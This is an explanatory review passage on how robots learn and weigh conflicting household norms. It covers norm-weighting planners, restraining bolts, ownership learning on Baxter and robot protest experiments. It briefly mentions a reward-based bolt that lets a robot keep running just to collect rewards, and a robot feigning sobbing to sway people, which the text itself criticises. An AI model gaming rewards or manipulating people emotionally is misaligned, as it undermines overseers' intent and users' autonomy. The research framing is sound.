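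A simple remedy is to keep each person's answers together and look for combinations that many people share. On the ward, this would reduce four possible policies to the two that somebody wants. It might also show that one group works days and the other nights, in which case the robot has found a difference between contexts.

Yes-or-no answers also leave out deontic force, which is how strongly a norm requires or forbids something. This prevents people from gaining influence by giving more extreme scores. But if twenty-five people on the ward slightly prefer the robot to knock and fifteen find the noise intolerable, the interval shows only that most people say yes.

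### Who sets the weights

Equal weights suited the library test, where participants were anonymous. In a home or hospital, the robot may have reasons to trust some people more than others. Some researchers have tried to estimate each trainer's reliability from their feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) proposes a method that does this while feedback is still arriving. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, combined yes-or-no feedback from several imperfect trainers and got more accurate results than with majority voting, weighted voting or a Bayesian method.

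These methods suit tasks with a correct answer that some trainers know better than others. When applied to norms, they can treat disagreement as error. Suppose Ana's sister moves in and agrees with Ana about the papers. A method that weights people's answers by how often they agree with the group would give Ben's less weight each time he objected, until they hardly counted. Before the sister moved in, the method would have had no basis for giving either Ana's or Ben's answers less weight.

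Learned weights may also favour predictable teachers. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), agents choosing among several teachers consistently preferred those who gave low but steady rewards over those who gave much higher but more variable ones. A robot with this tendency might listen more to Ben, who always says the same thing, than to Ana, who makes exceptions when guests are coming.

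People who build datasets also set weights, sometimes by giving certain people a weight of zero. In *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) collected more than 22,000 human judgments for a benchmark of robot behaviour. At least three annotators judged whether each behaviour was proper in a pictured scene, and the majority view became the correct answer. When agreement among the annotators was poor, experts could discard the behaviour.

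Fang and colleagues had also selected the annotators by their accuracy on 20 trial questions, treating the majority's answers as correct after an expert had adjusted them. They present the annotators' high agreement as a sign that the labels are reliable, but it results partly from this selection. One of their measures, a model's chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen annotator, preserves some disagreement, but only among people chosen partly for agreeing with the majority, and only on questions that survived the experts' review.

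*Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (2025) instead keeps unresolved disagreements between annotators as information about how people interpret social behaviour. Two trained annotators independently marked a robot's social errors and competences in videos, and could not settle their differences on 8.7% of the annotations. Data that includes these disagreements would be more useful to a robot that has to recognise when the people it lives with are likely to disagree.

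### A robot that trusts the first answer

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used uncertainty intervals on Pepper, a physical humanoid robot. They took it to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens at Penn State University. At each place, Pepper asked at most three questions about which of six actions were permitted there, such as talking quietly or walking around. It chose the questions at random, and an experimenter typed the answers. Three questions took about ten seconds. Ayub and Wagner set the limit because they thought many more questions would annoy people.

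Pepper stored the first answer about an action in a type of place as certain, either [1, 1] or [0, 0]. The experimenter said that talking quietly was not permitted in the first library but was permitted in the second, and the second answer changed the interval from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. The two answers were about different libraries and an experimenter typed both, so the study did not test what happens when two users disagree.

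Pepper finished with intervals for 24 of the 30 combinations of action and type of place. Eighteen of these intervals represented complete certainty. The other six were [0, 0.5] or [0.5, 1], which means that Pepper had received conflicting answers. It asked three questions in each of ten places, so after asking about all 24 combinations once, it had only six questions left for repeats. Every repeated question therefore got the opposite answer, and each of the 18 certain results rests on a single answer.

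When the second answer differs from the first, Pepper gives more weight to the first. A no followed by a yes gives [0, 0.5], centred on 0.25, and a yes followed by a no presumably gives [0.5, 1], centred on 0.75. In the office example, by contrast, the latest speakers counted for more. Ayub and Wagner do not state the weights they used, but the update rule of Sarathy and colleagues could not produce [0, 0.5] from two definite answers. With p₂ = 0.5, it would give [0.5, 0.5]. It would give [0, 0.5] if the second person had said "I don't know" instead of yes.

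Under that rule, further definite answers can never widen the interval, so a robot that treats the first answer as certain will remain certain after hearing them. Suppose Ana tells the robot that it may move the papers, and the robot stores [1, 1]. With p₂ = 0.1, Ben's objection changes this to [0.9, 0.9]. The robot is now certain that support for moving the papers is 90%, although one of the two people it asked objects. Ayub and Wagner assume that the person always gives correct answers, which does not help when two people give different answers about their own home. Starting from [0, 1] would at least keep the robot from becoming certain so soon.

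### Experiments with several live teachers

There appears to be no published experiment in which several people taught one physical robot norms they disagreed about. An experimenter supplied Pepper's answers, and Hsiung and colleagues used simulated teachers. *Active choice of teachers, learning strategies and goals* (2018) noted that most studies of socially guided learning consider only one teacher, although a household robot would interact with several users. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) still described most work on adapting robots to people as focused on a single user.

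The closest case is an older one involving a software agent. *Cobot* describes an agent that learned from rewards and punishments given by members of the online community LambdaMOO. Over five months, 254 people gave it 3,171 of these, and it learned the preferences of a number of them. This shows that an agent can learn from a crowd of real people, but not that it can learn a norm, because a reward may express only a preference. People also gave only about 12 rewards or punishments each on average, which is not much for learning what each of them wants.

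Live teachers matter because they may react to each other. Chi and Malle found that people change how they teach according to the robot's progress. If Ana teaches the robot on Monday to clear the papers and Ben undoes her teaching on Tuesday, Ana may think the robot has forgotten and teach it again.

With p₂ fixed at 0.1, many such alternating lessons would leave the interval with almost no width, centred at about 0.53 after each of Ana's lessons and 0.47 after each of Ben's. A robot that accepts norms above 0.5 would clear the papers whenever Ana had spoken last and leave them whenever Ben had, so both would have a reason to keep teaching it. If the robot instead counted only each person's latest answer, it would have one yes and one no, however often either repeated the lesson.

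## Acting when not every norm can be obeyed

If the robot has accepted both Ana's rule and Ben's, it has to break one of them on any evening when Ben's papers are on the table. The standard logic of obligation can't settle which one, because in that logic a single conflict implies that everything is obligatory.

### How one conflict spreads

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its standard version has an axiom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* calls "No Conflicts", that the robot can't be obliged both to do something and not to do it. Accepting both Ana's and Ben's instructions contradicts this axiom. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including an unrelated one such as "the robot must bake a cake". Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this deontic explosion.

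Dropping the axiom is not enough. If the robot can combine its obligations, it ought to both move the papers and not move them. That is impossible, and in classical logic an impossible act entails every other act. In standard deontic logic, anything that an obligatory act entails is also obligatory, so the robot must still bake the cake.

A natural repair is to let the robot combine obligations only when they are compatible. Giordani (2020) shows that the explosion comes back anyway. The argument is about reasons for acting, but the same steps work for obligations:

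1. Ana's rule obliges the robot to move the papers.
2. Moving the papers entails "moving the papers or baking a cake", so the robot ought to do one or the other.
3. Ben's rule obliges it to leave the papers. This is compatible with step 2, because the robot could leave the papers and bake a cake, so it can combine the two obligations.
4. The only way to satisfy both is to bake a cake, so the robot ought to bake one.

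Logicians can block such derivations in several ways, but according to *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), each gives up or weakens a principle that had seemed obvious, such as "ought implies can". Blocking the derivations also leaves the robot without a decision about the papers. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore have the robot calculate how well it can satisfy all its norms in the situation it faces, rather than derive its duties by logic.

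### Suspending a norm at a cost

In this method, each norm is a formula in linear temporal logic, such as "always, the rooms are clean", with a positive weight for its importance. The designer supplies both. The robot could then look for the policy most likely to satisfy every formula. When norms conflict, however, that probability is zero for every policy, so all policies look equally good. Kasenberg and Scheutz get round this by letting the robot suspend norms:

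1. A program turns each formula into an automaton, the kind of small state machine that norm inference also uses to keep track of a rule.
2. At every time step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it.
3. If the robot keeps a norm, that norm's automaton moves on as usual. If the robot suspends it, the automaton stays where it was, as if the step had not happened, and the robot pays the norm's weight.
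4. The robot combines the automata with its Markov decision process and finds the policy with the lowest expected violation cost.

This is the violation cost from norm inference, now weighted by each norm's importance:

violation cost = Σ γ^t × (sum of the weights of the norms suspended at step t)

Here γ is the discount factor. As the robot acts, it reconsiders which past steps to count as suspended, in case an unlucky event has changed which interpretation of the past carries the smallest penalty. It pursues any other goal only within the choices the norms leave open.

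Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Avoid damage to yourself | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

A one-step version shows how the weights work. A woman is on the phone, and there is broken glass in the next room. If the robot says nothing, she will walk in and cut herself with probability p. Interrupting her carries a certain penalty of 5, and staying silent carries an expected penalty of 40,000p. The robot should therefore interrupt when p is greater than 5/40,000, or 1 in 8,000. If it could not warn her and could only vacuum up the glass, damaging itself, it should do so when p is greater than 200/40,000, or 1 in 200.

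In the full simulations, the robot looks after two rooms. The person moves to the other room with probability 0.125 at each step and, in the first three scenarios, often makes new messes. The discount factor is 0.99.

| Scenario | Violation costs | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cleaning, with a battery that runs down | A short break for charging costs less than a dead battery, after which the rooms would stay dirty for good | Cleans for as long as it can, then recharges |
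| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Waiting: 2.97. Vacuuming: 200 | Waits, and cleans the other room if it gets dirty |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn the person | Ignoring it for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuuming: 200 | Vacuums up the glass and damages itself |
| Broken glass, with the person on the phone | Warning the person and leaving the glass: 103.96. Vacuuming: 200 | Interrupts the call and leaves the glass |

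Kasenberg says that the results matched the researchers' intuitions about the right behaviour. The same researchers chose the weights, so the scenarios show that the planner finds the option with the least weighted norm violation, but they don't show that the weights are right.

The last result also depends on the discount factor. After warning the person, the robot leaves broken glass on the floor for ever, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the total penalty for a permanently dirty room is only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, less than the penalty of 200 for damage now. With a discount factor of 0.995, the penalty for the same dirt would be 200 and the robot would clean up the glass. Few people would expect a technical setting to determine whether the robot cleans up. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that discounting future wrongs is debatable, but the alternatives they consider have problems too.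 A fixed time limit is equally short-sighted, and a long-run average gives no weight to temporary violations.

### How the wording of a norm changes its cost

The robot incurs a penalty for every time step in which it suspends a norm, so breaking a rule about a lasting state can bring a far larger total penalty than breaking a rule about a single event. Suppose Ana's rule is "the table is always clear in the evening", with a weight of 6, and Ben's is "never move my papers", with a weight of 8. If an evening has ten steps and there is no discounting, leaving the papers on the table brings a penalty of 6 × 10 = 60, while moving them takes one step and brings a penalty of 8. The robot therefore moves the papers, although Ben's rule has the larger weight.

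Ben could reword his rule as "my papers are always where I left them". Moving them would then carry a penalty of 8 × 10 = 80 over the same evening, and he would win, even though he wants the same thing in both cases. A designer could therefore settle a disagreement by accident when translating users' remarks into formulas, or by measuring time in minutes instead of hours. Before anyone relied on the weights, it would be sensible to compare the total penalty for each option over a typical evening.

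Unlike a robot with a single learned reward function, this one can tell Ben that it broke his rule at eight o'clock and explain why. However, the computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms can be kept or suspended in 16 combinations at each step, and twenty norms in over a million. The planner also requires the exact probability of every outcome of every action, which a robot in a real home never has.

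### Learning the weights from behaviour

Few people could say whether an injury is 8,000 times as bad as an interruption, so Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, infer the weights from what people do. Their algorithm starts with a set of norms and recordings of someone acting on them. A designer might write the norms, or a robot might infer them from behaviour.

For any set of weights, the planner above gives an optimal policy. The algorithm Kasenberg describes compares this policy with the one in the recordings, using relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the difference, so that the final weights give an optimal policy close to what the person did.

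Suppose someone interrupts a phone call over a 1-in-1,000 risk of injury but not over a 1-in-10,000 risk. If they are minimising the total weight of the norm violations they expect, an injury weighs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much to them as an interruption. Narrowing that range requires observing how they respond to a risk in between. Their behaviour reveals only the ratios between weights, because doubling every weight would leave the best policy unchanged.

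This causes trouble when the behaviour comes from several people. Suppose Ana interrupts calls for any risk of injury above 1 in 10,000, and Ben only for risks above 1 in 100. The robot watches them equally often when the risk is 1 in 1,000, so it sees an interruption half the time. An optimal policy mixes two actions only if they are equally bad. If an interruption has a weight of 5, an injury must therefore have a weight of 5,000, which matches neither Ana's weight of 50,000 nor Ben's of 500. The robot would then interrupt like Ana for risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but let the call continue like Ben for risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

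Fitting separate weights for Ana and Ben avoids this, but the robot can't simply average them afterwards. Since behaviour reveals only ratios, someone has to choose a unit, and the choice changes the result:

| What the designer fixes for both people | Ana's other weight | Ben's other weight | Average | Robot interrupts above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption = 5 | Injury = 50,000 | Injury = 500 | 25,250 | 1 in 5,050 |
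| Injury = 40,000 | Interruption = 4 | Interruption = 400 | 202 | 1 in 198 |

Both rows describe the same two people. The first average is close to Ana's view and the second is close to Ben's, and their behaviour gives no reason to prefer either row.

*MORAL* (2022) combines reward functions learned from several experts, and uses a person's answers to questions to trade them off where the experts' values conflict. It also learns unstated norms if the experts' demonstrations agree on them. A person still decides the trade-off, but in a home the result would depend on whether Ana or Ben answered the questions.

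Inverse norm conflict resolution is also hard to scale. Scheutz and Little write in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that the methods in this line of work were feasible only in small domains. Their faster replacement has no weights. If everyone the robot watches does the same thing in a given state, the new method treats that action as obligatory. If they do different things, it treats each of those actions as permitted.

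That inference is sound if everyone follows the same norms, as Scheutz and Little assume. In a supermarket, two shoppers who take different routes to the baskets show that both routes are fine. But if Ana moves Ben's papers and Ben leaves them in place, the robot would conclude that it may do either and choose whichever suits its task.

### Weights or strict priorities

If all norms are put on one scale, the robot can trade any of them against any other. The vacuum robot, for example, would accept a small enough chance of injury to avoid interrupting a phone call. Many people would object that some norms should never be traded off.

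The weights come closer to meeting this objection than they appear to. With a discount factor of 0.99, breaking all three other norms at every step forever would incur a total penalty of (1 + 5 + 200) × 100 = 20,600, about half the penalty for one immediate injury. The robot would therefore never accept a certain, immediate injury to obey the other norms. It makes such trades only when the injury is uncertain or far off.

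An alternative is a strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order because it works like alphabetical order. The robot first finds the policies that break the top norm least, then chooses among those by the second norm, and so on. No amount of tidiness can then make up for any increase in injuries. But because even a tiny difference on the top norm overrides every lower norm, a robot that puts preventing injury first would interrupt every phone call over a one-in-a-billion risk.

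*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. If the risk of a collision is zero in the garage and above zero on the road, the car will stay in the garage whatever its owner wants.

A designer could tell the robot to ignore risks below some cut-off and apply the strict order to the rest, but the cut-off would have to apply to the total risk across decisions, not to each decision. A robot that ignores a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times has taken a total risk of about 1 in 100.

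### Restraining bolts

Strict priorities have a practical advantage because people find it easier to rank norms than to give them numbers. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, show how to calculate the numbers from a ranking. "MORL" stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to pursue several goals with separate rewards. The paper received a distinguished paper award at the 2025 IJCAI artificial intelligence conference (Robohub, *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper*, 2025).

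A restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, is a set of temporal-logic formulas attached to a learning robot. In the original version, the robot earned an extra reward for satisfying a formula. This works badly for norms because a robot also complies with a norm when the norm doesn't apply, so it can keep itself running just to collect rewards. *Normative* restraining bolts instead describe violations and punish them. An automaton detects each violation, triggers the penalty, and then resets so that it can detect the next.

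At first, designers had to find the size of each penalty by trial and error. In the 2025 version, the designer ranks the norms, with the robot's own task always last, and an algorithm finds the penalties:

1. It computes every policy that would be best for some combination of penalties.
2. From these it picks the policy that respects the ranking.
3. It finds the smallest penalties that make this policy better than all the others.

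A robot that learns an optimal policy with these penalties is guaranteed to follow the ranking. Neufeld and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant's top-ranked norm was to reach the market before sunset and the second was to stay out of dangerous areas, but every route to the market crossed at least one. When given only the norm about dangerous areas, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. When given both, the merchant crossed one dangerous area to arrive on time but avoided another, even though that one led to more resources.

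The algorithm gave the top norm a penalty of 15.5 and the lower one a penalty of 57.5. The lower norm can have the larger penalty because each penalty also has to cancel out whatever the merchant would gain by breaking the norm, so the numbers depend on the map and the prices as well as the ranking. The penalties therefore do not express importance, which Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights are meant to do, and a robot explaining its actions to Ana should show her the ranking.

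Two further tests involved norms that households also use. One used a "contrary-to-duty" norm, which says what to do after breaking another norm. The merchant should avoid dangerous areas but, if attacked in one, should hand over the goods. When forced through the first dangerous area, the merchant handed over the goods and still avoided the second area. Ben could use a similar norm, that the robot should not move his papers but should keep them in order if it does, to reduce the harm on evenings when he loses.

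In the other test, the norms changed over time. At first the merchant was not allowed to cut wood, but after 15 time steps it could do so when it was carrying no wood. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood from the second once the permission applied, and then obeyed the ban again. The robot learns a separate value function for each norm, so a designer can switch a norm off without retraining the robot from scratch, though the penalties may need to be recalculated.

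For the merchant's two conflicting norms, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. It also requires a ranking that puts one norm above the other wherever they conflict, and Ana and Ben can't agree on that ranking.

### Loosening the ranking

The 2026 paper drops both the exact calculation and the strict order. It trains agents with many different combinations of penalties and scores their behavior. The score is the agent's success at its task plus its compliance with each norm, weighted by b^k for a norm of rank k. Two norms can share a rank. When b is close to 1, the norms count almost equally, and when b is large enough, the score reproduces the strict order.

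Suppose policies A and B do equally well at the task, but A complies with the top norm 1 percentage point less often than B and with the lower norm 20 points more often. With b = 10, the norms have weights of 100 and 10. Compared with B, A loses 1 on the top norm and gains 2 on the lower one, so A wins. With b = 100, the weights are 10,000 and 100. A then loses 100 and gains 20, so B wins.

Neufeld and colleagues tested this in the video game Pac-Man with two norms that directly conflict. The player must eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and must never eat ghosts. The first norm had priority. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, and trained both with the same penalties:

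| | First norm broken | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without norms | 73% of games | 3.64 | 85% |
| PPO with both norms | 4% of games | 1.03 | 82% |
| DQN with both norms | 41% of games | 0.09 | 18% |

PPO came close to the best possible result, since obeying the first norm means eating one ghost. DQN broke the higher-priority norm in two games out of five. Setting the right penalties is therefore not enough if the agent fails to learn the policy they favor.

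Neufeld and colleagues also tested increasing values of b in a version where the player could eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. As b increased, compliance with the top norm improved only slightly, while compliance with the lower one got much worse. This supports loosening the order, at least in a game where chance plays a large part. But loosening it brings back the trade-offs that strict priorities were meant to rule out, with b determining how much weight one norm gets relative to the other.

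For norms that a whole household accepts, a loosened ranking seems the best of these options. People can state the ranking, the designer can show them the effects of different values of b, and the robot will still leave the garage. Ana and Ben could probably agree that preventing injuries comes before tidiness. But they would not agree on whether her rule about the table or his rule about the papers comes first, so the robot needs a reason to put one person's rule first, such as an argument from one of them or the fact that the papers belong to Ben.

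## Deciding whose word counts: ownership and role

A designer can give each person sole authority over certain things, such as their own belongings. Ben would then decide about his papers and Ana about hers, however often or forcefully either of them spoke, and the robot might not need to compare how strongly they feel. Authority can also depend on role, as when a hospital ward's pharmacist decides about medication and its cleaners decide about floors.

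A robot that works this way has to know who owns what, and what it may not do with other people's things. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system that learns both. The system ran on Baxter, a two-armed robot.

### Rules, permissions and owners

The system stores three kinds of information:

- **Rules** forbid an action under certain conditions. "forbid trash if ownedBy any" means that the robot must not throw away anything that somebody owns. A rule can also protect one person's things, or refer to an object's colour or location. The robot may do anything that no rule forbids.
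- **Permissions for single objects** allow or forbid one action on one object. Some are exceptions to a rule, as when the robot may handle all of Blake's belongings except a favourite pencil. They are also the examples from which the robot learns its rules.
- **Ownership probabilities** give the chance that a particular person owns a particular object. For one object they can add up to more than 1, because several people may own it together.

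Tan and colleagues illustrate all three with one interruption. A cleaning robot reaches for a mug to take it to the sink, and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot learns that Casey owns the mug, which changes an ownership probability, and that it should not pick up this mug, which is a permission for a single object. The reason given also suggests a rule that would protect Casey's other belongings.

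The rule is the hardest part to get right, because one remark fits many rules. The robot might conclude that it should not pick up Casey's things, anybody's things or, if the mug is red, red things. When a prohibition fits none of its existing rules, the program starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything. It then adds conditions until the rule covers as few as possible of the objects that people have said the robot may handle. If someone later allows an action that a rule forbids, the program adds an exception to the rule.

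People can also state a rule directly, and the program narrows the rule if it conflicts with earlier permissions. Tan and colleagues reason that "Don't touch my stuff!" often means "not while I'm using it", but almost never means the robot should leave everyone's stuff alone.

Suppose Ben stops the robot from moving his tax return and his receipts, and Ana lets it move her magazine. The rule "forbid move if ownedBy Ben" fits all three examples. If Ben's papers were on the table and the magazine was on the sofa, "forbid move if inArea table" fits them too. The robot needs another example, such as Ben's papers on a chair, to tell the two rules apart.

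### From a prohibition to an owner

Often a person will only say "Don't pick that up". A robot that knows a rule about owned objects can infer that this one probably has an owner. Tan and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(Casey owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | Casey owns it) × P(Casey owns it) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot's only rule is "forbid pickUp if ownedBy any". From the mug's location, the robot estimates a probability of 0.3 that Casey owns it and 0.2 that Alexis does. If these are independent, the probability that the mug has at least one owner, and therefore that the rule forbids picking it up, is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If Casey owns the mug, the rule certainly applies, so the remark raises the probability for Casey to 1 × 0.3 / 0.44 = 0.68. The probability for Alexis rises to 0.2 / 0.44 = 0.45.

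The increase is smaller if another of the robot's rules could explain the remark. Suppose the robot also has a rule against picking up dirty things, and there is a 50% chance that the mug is dirty. The probability that some rule forbids picking it up is then 1 − 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.72, and the remark raises the probability for Casey only to 0.3 / 0.72 = 0.42. If none of the robot's rules mention ownership, the remark does not change the probabilities.

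A robot with few rules can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about who owns an object. If its only rule is about ownership and Casey is the only person it knows, any prohibition makes it certain that Casey owns the object, even if the speaker meant that the object, say a mug, was hot. Tan and colleagues partly guard against this by having the robot look for new rules when more than 10% of people's instructions contradict its current ones. Otherwise, the robot keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

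Before acting, the robot compares the probability that a rule forbids the action with an obedience threshold, which the user sets. In Tan and colleagues' example, the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis. At a threshold of 0.7 it would leave the wallet alone, but at 0.8 it would throw the wallet away.

It would be safer for a robot to be much more cautious about throwing things away than about moving them, because throwing something away by mistake does more harm. The right level of caution also depends on the object. *EgoAsk* (2026) includes emotional value among the things a household robot has to learn about people's belongings, and a robot can't judge a photograph's emotional value from its price.

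### How well the robot learned

Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks, five owned by each of three people and five unowned. The robot had to learn not to throw away owned blocks, not to pick up one particular person's blocks and not to collect red ones. It was told which actions were allowed for either all, half or a quarter of the blocks. (One passage in the paper has three-quarters instead of half.) The table gives the accuracy of the rules it learned, averaged over 100 trials.

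| | All blocks | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot knows the owners for certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Robot is 40–80% sure of the owners | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |
| Robot assumes everything is allowed | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

With less information, the learned rules often differed in meaning from the real ones, even when they gave the right answer for most blocks. A robot using such rules might behave well until it encountered a new object, such as a new mug.

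The robot also had to guess who owned a block from its position, its colour and who had handled it recently. After learning the owners of half the blocks, it was about 90% accurate on the others. If accuracy counts each pairing of a person and a block, a robot that always answered "not the owner" would score 75%. The task was also easier than it would be in most shared flats, because each person's blocks lay close together and people handled their own blocks 100 times as often as other people's.

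In a further test, the robot had to throw away or collect every block it was allowed to, and it received a correction after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes on each task. When collecting blocks, it did better than a robot that assumed everything was allowed, which would have made 8.75 mistakes, and one that refused everything, which would have made 11.25. When throwing blocks away, it did better than a robot that assumed everything was allowed, which would have made 15 mistakes, but worse than one that refused everything, which would have made five because only five blocks had no owner. For an action as drastic as throwing things away, a robot that is still learning does better to refuse by default.

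Tan and colleagues then filmed Baxter in three short demonstrations but report no success rates for them. In one, Baxter was clearing a workspace and about to throw away a red object when a user, Xuan, said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter stopped, and also left the other red objects alone because it correctly predicted that they were Xuan's. When another user, Jake, then told Baxter to throw away the object Xuan had claimed, it apologised and refused.

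Baxter did not weigh Jake's order against Xuan's, because Jake had no right to decide what happened to the object. A robot that averaged its users' wishes would have counted one instruction for the action and one against, and might have obeyed Jake if he had repeated his order.

### When two people claim the same thing

Xuan's protection ended when Jake said that the object was his alone. When Jake repeated the order, Baxter threw the object away without asking Xuan or requiring Jake to prove his claim.

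If Jake had claimed the object without denying that it was also Xuan's, the system would have recorded them as joint owners. Xuan's rule would presumably still have applied, so Baxter should still have refused. The system therefore gives each joint owner a veto, but lets one cancel the other's by claiming sole ownership. This rewards people for overstating their claims, much as a numerical feedback scale rewards them for giving extreme scores. As a simple precaution, the robot could do nothing irreversible to a disputed object until both claimants agree.

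*Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reviews psychological research on why people feel that something is theirs. Controlling an object, knowing it well and putting effort into it all contribute to this feeling, regardless of who legally owns it. If Ben bought an armchair and Ana reupholstered it, each could sincerely call it "my chair".

Hashimoto and colleagues also point out that earlier systems, including Baxter's, have trouble telling an owner from a borrower. In their system, a language model scores each possible owner using some background on each person and a record of who has used the object. A statistical method called conformal prediction turns the scores into a set of plausible owners, and the robot asks a question only when that set is large. In a simulated home, the system identified exactly the right owner or owners 98.8% of the time, and it also did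 well with borrowed and shared objects. *COOL* (2026) describes a physical robot that learned ownership in an office from long observation and could adapt when an object changed owners. The robot did not ask people for clarification, which its developers left to future work.

These advances make a robot less likely to mistake Ben's papers for Ana's. They help less with the armchair, because Hashimoto and colleagues scored their system against a correct answer, and Ana and Ben's case may not have one.

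Ownership also leaves part of the dispute over the papers unsettled, because the papers are Ben's but the table belongs to both him and Ana, and Ana's instruction was about the table. Tan and colleagues' rules can only forbid actions by the robot, so they cannot express a duty that Ben might owe Ana to keep a shared table usable. The researchers note that lawyers often treat ownership as a collection of rights and duties that several people can divide among themselves, but they leave that approach to future work. Under such a scheme, Ben could decide who reads his papers or throws them away, while he and Ana would both have a say in how long anything stays on the table. The robot might then be free to carry the papers to Ben's desk.

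### When someone owns the robot

The robot, like the papers, has an owner. If Ana bought the robot, obeying its owner means moving the papers, while obeying the papers' owner means leaving them. A designer who decides to "respect ownership" still has to choose which owner the robot obeys.

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, polled people about owning a care robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results from 325 responses. In one of the poll's two cases, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself, asks the robot for a drink although her doctor has told her to stop drinking. In the other, Jack, who is severely obese and has recently had a stroke, asks for junk food against medical advice.

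More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should comply at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Nearly half of those who said a patient's own robot should *always* obey said somebody else's robot *never* should. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it.

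The poll is weak evidence of public opinion because the respondents chose to take part. They answered an open invitation on Robohub, *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015). The invitation told readers what the poll was about and quoted someone from an earlier poll who had said, "I bought the car. It should protect me." Each respondent also judged both versions of each case, so they could see that only the owner had changed. The invitation and the paired cases probably made ownership seem more important than it otherwise would have.

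The even split on the direct question may mean that respondents took ownership as a clue to what the people involved had agreed. A patient who accepts a hospital's robot may also have accepted the hospital's rules, whereas a patient who buys a robot has made no such agreement. The poll did not ask about this. If this explanation is right, a robot should follow what people agreed to, regardless of who paid for the robot, and a hospital that never discussed its rules with Emma could not impose them on her just because it had paid.

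Some respondents said that people may do what they like with their property, others put the patient's health first, and a third group looked for compromises. One person suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey, and another that the patient and the doctor program it together. The second idea seems better because it settles who decides before anyone wants a drink. A robot could also weigh the reasons that a patient and a caregiver give, regardless of who paid for the robot.

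### Orders that nobody has the authority to give

Ben may do what he likes with his papers, but he can't authorise the robot to burn them in the living room. Some orders break a norm no matter who gives them, and a robot should object to them even when they come from its owner.

A robot's objection to an order can work. In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz (2014) had students order a small humanoid robot to knock down towers made of cans. The robot had just appeared to finish building the red tower and had said it was proud of it. In the protest condition, it answered the first order to destroy the tower with "Look, I just built the red tower!" After the second order it said it had worked hard, and after the third it knelt and made sobbing noises. After the fourth it walked slowly towards the tower. An experimenter controlled the robot throughout.

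| Experiment | Students who left the red tower standing |
|---|---|
| 1, no protest | 0 of 10 |
| 1, protest by the robot that built the tower | 4 of 10 |
| 2, the same protest | 8 of 13 |
| 3, protest by another robot on the builder's behalf | 7 of 14 |

The paper elsewhere implies 7 of 13 for the second experiment. Briggs and Scheutz report a significant difference in the first experiment (p = .043), but their test was one-sided, and a two-sided test gives about .087. The later experiments make chance an unlikely explanation, because about half of the 37 students who faced a protest left the tower standing, compared with none of the ten who faced none.

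Whether the robot protested for itself or for another robot made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for a robot that has to speak up for Ben while he is out. But students lost almost nothing by sparing the tower, and Briggs and Scheutz doubt that many would have spared it if that had meant giving up a sizeable payment. Some students bargained with the robot and offered to help it rebuild. One tried to trick it into knocking down both towers by putting a yellow one in front of the red one.

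Briggs and Scheutz also worry that a robot pretending to suffer can upset people, encourage lonely people to become attached to it, and push its users towards bad ends as easily as good ones. They suggest testing whether a plain appeal to a principle, such as not destroying another's property, would work as well. For a robot in a home, the plain appeal seems better even if it persuades fewer people. If the robot sobbed whenever Ana asked it to move Ben's papers, it would be manipulating her on his behalf.

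### What a robot implies when it asks a question

A robot can also weaken a norm by accident. When an order is ambiguous, many systems ask what the speaker meant before they check whether the order is acceptable. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) gives the example of a robot that is told to punch Sean and asks which Sean. The question suggests that the robot might punch someone, even if it never would.

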